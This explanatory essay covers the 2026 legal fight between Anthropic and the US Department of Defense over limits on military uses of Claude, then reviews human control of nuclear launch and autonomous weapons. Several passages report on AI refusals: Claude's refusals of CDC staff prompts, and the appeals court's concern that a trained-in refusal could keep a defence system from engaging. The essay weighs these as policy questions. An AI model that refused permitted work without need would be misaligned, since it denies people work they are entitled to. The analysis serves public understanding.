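In Project Vend, Anthropic both made the model and chose its job. When a customer buys a model, the maker and the buyer can disagree about its job. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, took such a disagreement to two federal courts. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

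### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public version. By January 2026 that policy permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Despite those limits, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

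In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so accepting Anthropic's restrictions would have required an exception to his order.

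Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

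Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

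Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The department's case

Elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, are responsible for how the country fights. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. A company that forbids a lawful use overrides that process, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. After the appeals court ruled, Michael wrote that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Amodei himself had written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, so the dispute was about his two exceptions.

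The other half of the case concerns reliability in operations. Somebody has to decide whether a given operation counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare", and a commander cannot wait for lawyers to do it. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The evidence on the second incident is thin. It is unclear from the record what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, an officer who heard about the conversation might reasonably ask whether Anthropic would object to a later operation.

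A developer can also train limits into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A refusal delays a health agency's work, but it could lead to deaths in a military unit.

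Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI taking the business while reserving control over lawful uses. This seems to be the best version of the department's argument, because it leaves Anthropic free to decline the work.

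### The company's case

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude could not do the job reliably. Language models sometimes produce answers that their makers or users did not intend, and the risk grows when they act without supervision. A mistake in choosing a target may kill people before anyone notices it. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise. On this view, the limit is like the maximum load that a manufacturer prints on a crane.

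Anthropic's argument about surveillance was different. It said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. If a company may decline to sell a product for a particular use, and the buyer may go elsewhere, they don't have to settle who is right.

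Anthropic's two justifications each have a weakness, though neither weakness obliges it to sell. The reliability argument holds only while the models are unreliable, and someone has to judge when that changes. The department tests each Claude model before deployment, in scenarios like those it plans to use the model for, so it has some claim to be the better judge of whether a model is reliable enough for a military task. The surveillance argument will still apply as models improve, but it rests on a political judgement that the law is inadequate, and Congress has a better claim than a company to make that judgement for the country.

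The immediate stakes may also have been smaller than the rhetoric on both sides suggested. Fox News (2026) reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran but said humans make the final decisions. The department was therefore asking for freedom to use Claude in ways it said it was not using AI, and Anthropic was refusing a role that nobody had publicly given its model.

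### Two statutes, two rulings

Both designations rest on the term "supply chain risk", which Congress defined differently in two laws. In 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed to protect military systems from hostile suppliers, it means the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. In 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, it means the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported.

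Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic under the first law on 27 August 2026. The appeals court ruled two to one against it under the second on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026; MeriTalk).

| Issue | Judge Lin | Appeals court majority |
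|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Does an open refusal of contract terms create a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about covert acts by adversaries | It can, whatever the supplier's motive |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the missing advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, the error was harmless |
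| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin thought a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking questions or holding out for particular terms. The statute before the majority in Washington did not require an adversary. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the test is what a supplier does to its product, and training a model to refuse tasks is enough to meet it.

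Henderson thought this far too broad. She argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The statute's wording partly supports her, because the words just before "otherwise manipulate" describe hostile acts such as sabotage and malicious functions. But the majority is right that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "adversary" in the other.

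The two courts also disagreed about motive, which no difference in wording explains. A government body may not punish someone for protected speech, so Lin asked whether the department would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, and concluded that it would not have. The limits had been in place for two years without any complaint about security. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth attacked its politics in their posts. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department acted because Anthropic refused the clause, not because it supported regulating AI.

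Lin had more evidence than the posts. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures first, and she found nothing to show that he had. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. She also reviewed more government actions than the appeals court did, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, a ban the government admitted had no basis in statute. Punishment is the natural explanation for a ban that covers a contractor's unrelated business, but a less obvious one for keeping Claude out of the department's own systems, which is all that the Washington case concerned.

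### Whether Anthropic could enforce its limits

The courts had to decide how much power a maker keeps over a model it has delivered. The department first said that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude on the department's systems or see what users type. The government dropped the claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

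The department then argued that Anthropic could build its views into the next version of its model. Katsas accepted this, writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might fail to engage when needed. Lin pointed out that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it, and that it had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change.

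Lin's answer on urgency is persuasive, because nobody can change the model without the knowledge of a customer who installs it himself. Katsas has a point about the broader risk. A model might behave well in a thousand tests and still refuse in a situation nobody thought to test, and training it to refuse some requests makes this somewhat more likely. The same reasoning would apply to every laboratory that trains its models this way, as all the leading ones do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

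The appeals court also gave heavy weight to the military setting. In April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on national security, but she did not think its conduct was consistent with its fears. In April 2026, for example, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk a month earlier, had begun using Mythos, the company's newest model at the time.

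### The position since October

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of its military contracts, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and the related actions by other agencies, but the § 4713 exclusion remains in force. The department had set a 30 September deadline to end all its work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors must remove Claude from military work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they may still use it for other customers.

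On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, preferably with all its judges sitting. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published two days later, Morse (2026) predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the breadth of the majority's reading also make a rehearing plausible. The government's appeal against Lin's first, temporary injunction is on hold until the Washington case ends.

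### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just taken his customer, so the memo is poor evidence of what the deal contains. Hegseth's January order suggests that any laboratory signing a new contract had to accept the "any lawful use" clause, whatever technical safeguards it added.

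Those safeguards may be no safer for a supplier than Anthropic's contract terms. A filter that blocks certain requests is a limit the maker builds into the product, which is the kind of limit that worried the appeals court. If the department disliked OpenAI's safety layer, the majority's reading of § 4713 could cover it too.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In the California case, 38 employees of leading AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

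### How far a supplier can limit an agent's role

Anthropic had three ways to limit Claude's role, and each had a weakness. It could write limits into the contract, but it could not see how the department used Claude, so it had to rely on the department to obey them. It could train the model to refuse, which works without anyone watching, but such refusals are blunt, as the disease-control staff found, and a customer can test the model and reject it. It could also stop supplying new models, but the department ran the old ones itself, so Anthropic could not take them back.

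These limits hold only while the customer needs the supplier. The department gave itself six months to replace Claude, and during that time it still needed a company it had called a threat. Because the leading laboratories are so close in capability, six months would usually be long enough for a rival to catch up. But Mythos gave Anthropic something others lacked, and parts of the government reportedly found ways to work with the company.

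The law also determines how much a refusal costs. Normally a supplier that rejects a customer's terms loses the contract, which in this case was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the combined measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. That estimate included the effect of the ban on commercial dealings, which Lin has since blocked. A smaller company facing even a fraction of that loss would probably accept the government's terms, so the designation affects negotiations even when the government never uses it.

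In July 2026 a defence bill in Congress included language that would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would protect a supplier that refused the terms, but the Pentagon could still give the same role to another company's model. Only a limit on the Pentagon itself could prevent that.

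## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons: what states reserve for humans

Anthropic tried to keep a decision about force with people when it refused to let Claude pick and attack targets. Governments also reserve such decisions for people, but far more readily for nuclear weapons than for other arms. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

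### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in case an American first strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) and a War on the Rocks article by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre give similar accounts of how it reportedly worked.

1. Someone in authority switched the system on.
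2. Radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked for contact with the leadership and waited a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal came, the system bypassed the normal chain of command and passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

With Perimeter, Soviet leaders conditionally delegated their launch authority in advance, much as in Ibrahim and Li's scheme, and let a machine determine whether the condition was met. The missiles would not fire unless an officer acted, which made him a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But he would have had little to go on except the system's finding that a bomb had exploded and Moscow was silent.

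The system needed both an explosion and a loss of contact, so one false reading would not have been enough to trigger it. Its weak point was that if the leaders were alive but cut off, the same loss of contact that transferred their authority would also have stopped them from taking it back.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who are sure their country would retaliate have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Senior Russian officials said in 2011 that the system still worked. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to human commanders in some circumstances.

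### What nuclear states have promised

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, and the wording of these statements differs in important ways.

| Date | Who | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK | The country's nuclear weapons, "at all times" |
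| August 2022 | US, UK and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | US and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | US | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
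| 2026 | Russia | No particular step, but human judgment plays "a decisive role" |

Pakistan has also endorsed the principle. The US Congress wrote a version of it into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

The 2022 pledge by the three Western powers covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it, while the statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 covers only the decision. If software collected the warning data, concluded that an attack was under way and recommended a launch, and nobody checked its work, that would break the 2022 pledge. It would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi statement as long as a person gave the order.

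Perimeter would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording too, since an officer makes the final choice. Russia never joined that statement. Its own report to the 2026 NPT conference refers to strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leadership, which is hard to reconcile with a system designed to work after contact with those leaders is lost.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution 80/23 on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that states still had not agreed on definitions or on limits to how nuclear forces may use AI, and that the major nuclear-armed states were not in active talks on enforcing the principle of human control.

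Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had a good opportunity to widen the US–Chinese statement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their joint declaration doesn't mention AI. Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) prints the text, whose four points concern UN reform, supplies of refined oil, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

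AI could come up in that dialogue, but the leaders set no timetable for it, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good.

### Control before the launch order

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that if he had, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation. Petrov's job was to interpret the warning, and a pledge that reserves only the final launch decision for humans would not have kept a human in that job.

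The Soviets also used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. People kept control of every launch decision, but they would have based it on a distorted view of the threat.

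A leader also has to allow for how rare real attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that an early-warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. Even if the system never misses a real attack, about 99% of its alarms will be false. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% will still be false. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so every alarm of one so far has been false, and developers have little real data for training an AI system to recognise an attack.

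People find it hard to stay sceptical of a machine, even when they intend to. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Strangelove redux" (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the experimenters about other evidence that had not existed. A president might likewise remember weighing an AI system's assessment more carefully than he had.

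In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the group's executive director, also worries that software may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative ones. The software would then control which options they consider when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. He adds that AI may leave less time for judgment.

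Software could give a leader more time to decide, or less. If she has twelve minutes and software cuts the checking from six minutes to one, she gains five minutes to think. She loses them if the enemy's forces also move faster, or if her staff expect an answer as soon as the analysis is ready.

Conventional systems can also create nuclear danger. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A state that suffered a cyberattack on the conventional part might then think its nuclear arsenal was under attack. Planners call action against a missile before it takes off "left of launch," and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and identify what to disable beforehand. A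 wrong prediction could start a war before any human in a nuclear chain of command had a warning to assess.

Sources disagree about how far militaries have brought AI into nuclear command and control. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. Scharre and Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They added that the Pentagon was using AI to protect nuclear command systems against hackers. Both accounts may be partly right, because tools that the military adopted for ordinary intelligence can end up informing nuclear decisions without anyone classing them as nuclear. Some uses look harmless or helpful. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees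 opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

In *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, *Arms Control Today*, November 2026), Kimball argues that states need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. He proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would help even if states never agreed on what AI may do, because a leader who does not have to respond within minutes can wait for better evidence.

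An article in War on the Rocks instead suggests a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch that would apply whether or not a person is in the loop. The advantage is that this limit would cover errors in warning data and analysis, which a rule about the launch button does not. But someone would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and states would probably produce estimates that suited them.

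### The argument for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" because hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to react than older missiles do. An enemy that could destroy American command and communications before the president gave an order might think it could escape retaliation. If a machine could order the response, killing the president would not prevent retaliation, so the enemy would be less likely to attack.

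This argument about deterrence is coherent, and it is roughly why the Soviets built Perimeter. Most objections concern what would happen if the machine were wrong. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has since served in the Pentagon, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that automation bias counts against the idea. Because of this bias, a person with veto power might not use it. Hackers could also try to trigger or disable such a system, and disconnecting it from the internet would not be enough to stop them, as the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

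The speed of machines is also a problem. The flash crash of 2010 took only minutes, and although the stock market recovered from it, a city hit by a mistaken nuclear launch would not recover.

The problem that worries Lowther and McGiffin also has less dangerous solutions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend strengthening second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Better protected forces and communications would reduce the fear of a decapitating attack, one that kills the leadership, and so reduce the reason to automate. A president could also delegate launch authority in advance to commanders who would probably survive, as Eisenhower did. Delegating to people has its own risks, such as a rogue officer, but an officer can still judge that a warning is false, as Petrov did.

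### Threats that a machine would carry out

Perimeter was meant to deter an attack on the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether an aggressor could use a similar system to get its way. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying one out invites retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window shows that he will not swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a threat believable in the same way, because the risk of retaliation would not stop a computer unless someone programmed it to take that risk into account.

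Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Each respondent read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin has vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had done so. In one variant Putin kept the launch decision, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should cross Putin's red line anyway.

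The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each variant. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat that Putin would carry out himself. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20% against 10.9%), and they rated the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher.

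The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because the automated variant stressed that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this contrast for the second experiment, which they ran with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

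For the third experiment, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Because the group was small, each member read both variants, in random order.

| Average answer by members of parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
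| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Members of parliament did not find the automated threat significantly more credible or more prone to accident, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line, or ten or eleven of the 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their own estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer once it is running, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them.

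The effect is modest, and one feature of the design probably strengthened it. Respondents learned as a fact, confirmed by British and American intelligence, that Russia had switched the system on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether that was true.

If automation makes a threat more effective, leaders have a reason to automate and a stronger reason to claim falsely that they have. A bluff brings some of the coercive benefit with none of the risk of malfunction, and no government is going to publish its source code to prove the claim. Other governments would know this and might discount the threat. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threat can work without being certain, and that the claim would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war or who distrusted his own generals. A leader caught bluffing would find it harder to convince others the next time.

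Critics of pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions tend to overlook that these pledges make it harder to bluff about automated launch. A leader who has made one must either admit to breaking it or give up the bluff. Admitting it may do little damage to a leader who is already invading a neighbour. The damage would be greater if the pledge were a treaty, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated launch, written into each country's domestic law. They also recommend that states threaten sanctions against anyone they catch building such a system.

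### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, using its sensors and a target description that people gave it in advance. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to A News. A drone whose pilot steers it and fires its weapons remotely is not autonomous, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, since it can follow a simple rule such as "fire at anything approaching at the speed of a missile".

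The operator decides whether to start such a weapon, and the weapon chooses the individual targets. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, still applies to both decisions. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that following these rules becomes difficult when nobody can predict or limit what the weapon will do.

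The ICRC proposes that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and regulate the rest. The restrictions it has recommended since 2021 include limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and on the scale of its use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

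Under this split, a drone that searches for human figures and attacks them would be illegal. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be legal within limits. So, probably, would a drone that attacks tanks, because it searches for vehicles, even though tanks have crews. "Unpredictable" will be harder to apply, since a weapon that recognises tanks reliably in open desert may confuse them with tractors on a farm, so its legal status might depend on the terrain.

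### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons. According to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

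"Judgment" is a looser requirement than "control". A commander who sends a drone to attack any warship in a stretch of open sea for two hours has used judgment about the place, the time and the likely targets without controlling the individual attacks. Advocates of "meaningful human control" usually want a person to have enough information, time and power to affect particular attacks, or at least to stop them. Whether the directive's standard differs from theirs in practice depends on how strictly the Pentagon reads "appropriate". The directive leaves that word open because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

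Russia objects to the term "meaningful human control", arguing that international law does not clearly define it. This is true, but the lack of a definition also suits Russia, which has opposed negotiating the instrument that could supply one.

The directive binds only the department that issued it, and a secretary of defence can rewrite it without Congress's approval. It permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a clause allowing "any lawful use" would have covered the role that Anthropic refused to give Claude.

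### The Geneva review conference

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

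UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC asked for an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The October figure is higher partly because the resolution left room for non-binding rules and partly because not every UN member belongs to the convention.

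Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some governments think existing humanitarian law is enough. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want.

The conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes beyond discussion, because the experts now have a text to write. But consensus will still apply in 2028, so opponents could block a protocol.

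Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. That might well produce a treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out of it, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines.

### Why rivals agreed on one and not the other

The states that pledged to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands gave up very little. Leaders have little wish to share the power to launch, and authoritarian leaders have even less. In China, operational authority over nuclear launches rests with one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Xi holds both posts, so his promise to keep the decision in human hands left it with him. Nuclear specialists also did not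 see AI as pressing. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that they felt they had plenty of other problems.

Autonomous weapons are useful to the armies that would have to give them up. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but jamming is less effective against a drone that can finish its attack alone. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect states to buy millions of drones, which people would struggle to manage without autonomy.

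Jamming gives armies a better military reason for autonomy than the number of drones does, because a person can't approve a strike over a link that the enemy has cut. If 10,000 drones each needed one minute of a person's attention a day, the work would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts, which any large army could staff. However, attacks tend to come in waves, so the work would not be spread evenly.

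The consequences of a mistake also differ. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made it, so even rivals share an interest in preventing one. A country may accept the risk of a mistaken drone strike, which kills people on one side.

But the contrast is partly between two kinds of document. The nuclear pledges are political statements without definitions, and no group of nuclear rivals has turned them into a treaty. States have made political statements about autonomous weapons too. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, promoted by the United States and its allies, which includes a recommendation on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Russia and the United States might have agreed if campaigners had asked only for a general promise that humans will remain responsible for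 weapons. Russia has said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force.

The nuclear pledges also do not cover conventional weapons that could cause a nuclear crisis. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk. Autonomous drones that attacked a missile base or an early-warning radar could provoke retaliation even if people made every nuclear decision on both sides. The talks on autonomous weapons have paid noticeably less attention to this danger than to protecting civilians.

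### Checking who decides

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their silos, but nobody can tell from outside whether a launch order needs a person. The evidence is in software and procedures that states keep secret because an enemy could use them to find a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify.

Human control over autonomous weapons is also hard to verify. The same drone may be able to attack with or without asking permission, depending on a setting that an army can change after inspectors leave. The wreckage of a target looks the same in either case. A news article notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A state accused of using autonomous weapons can therefore claim that an operator approved the strike, and that state holds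 the records that could settle the matter.

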